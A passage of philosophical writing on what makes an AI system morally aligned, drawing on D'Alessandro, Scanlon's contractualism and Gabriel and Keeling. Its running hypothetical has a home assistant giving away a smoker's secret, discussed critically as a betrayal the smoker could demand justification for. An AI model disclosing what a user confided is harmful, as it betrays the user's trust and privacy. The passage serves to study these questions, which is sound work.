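This is compatible with D'Alessandro's minimal conditions for a morally aligned system. Its rules must be able to assess almost any act, largely guide its behaviour, and have a good claim to count as moral. A system could meet these conditions without caring about its relations with others. It could also care about people's suffering or about keeping its word, and so have considerations that count against harming or betraying them. It would still lack the further concern that Scanlon describes in his answer to the question of acceptance.

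Scanlon could say that the system has reason to value mutual recognition whether or not it does, as he can say about an indifferent torturer. That reply seems less secure for an AI system, because the torturer is missing out on a relation with other people that he could have had, and it isn't clear that an AI system could stand in this relation at all. If it couldn't, the people who build and run it still could. When a home assistant gives away the smoker's secret, the smoker can demand a justification from them, and they have reason to care whether they can give one. This fits Gabriel and Keeling's concern with justifying the operation of AI systems to the people it affects.

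The assistant may then keep the secret because disclosure would distress the smoker, or because it treats the smoker's request as binding. But an assistant that responds only to distress may be sure that the smoker will never find out and that telling would have no other consequences. In that case, it will keep the secret only if it follows a rule against telling even when it sees no harm in doing so.
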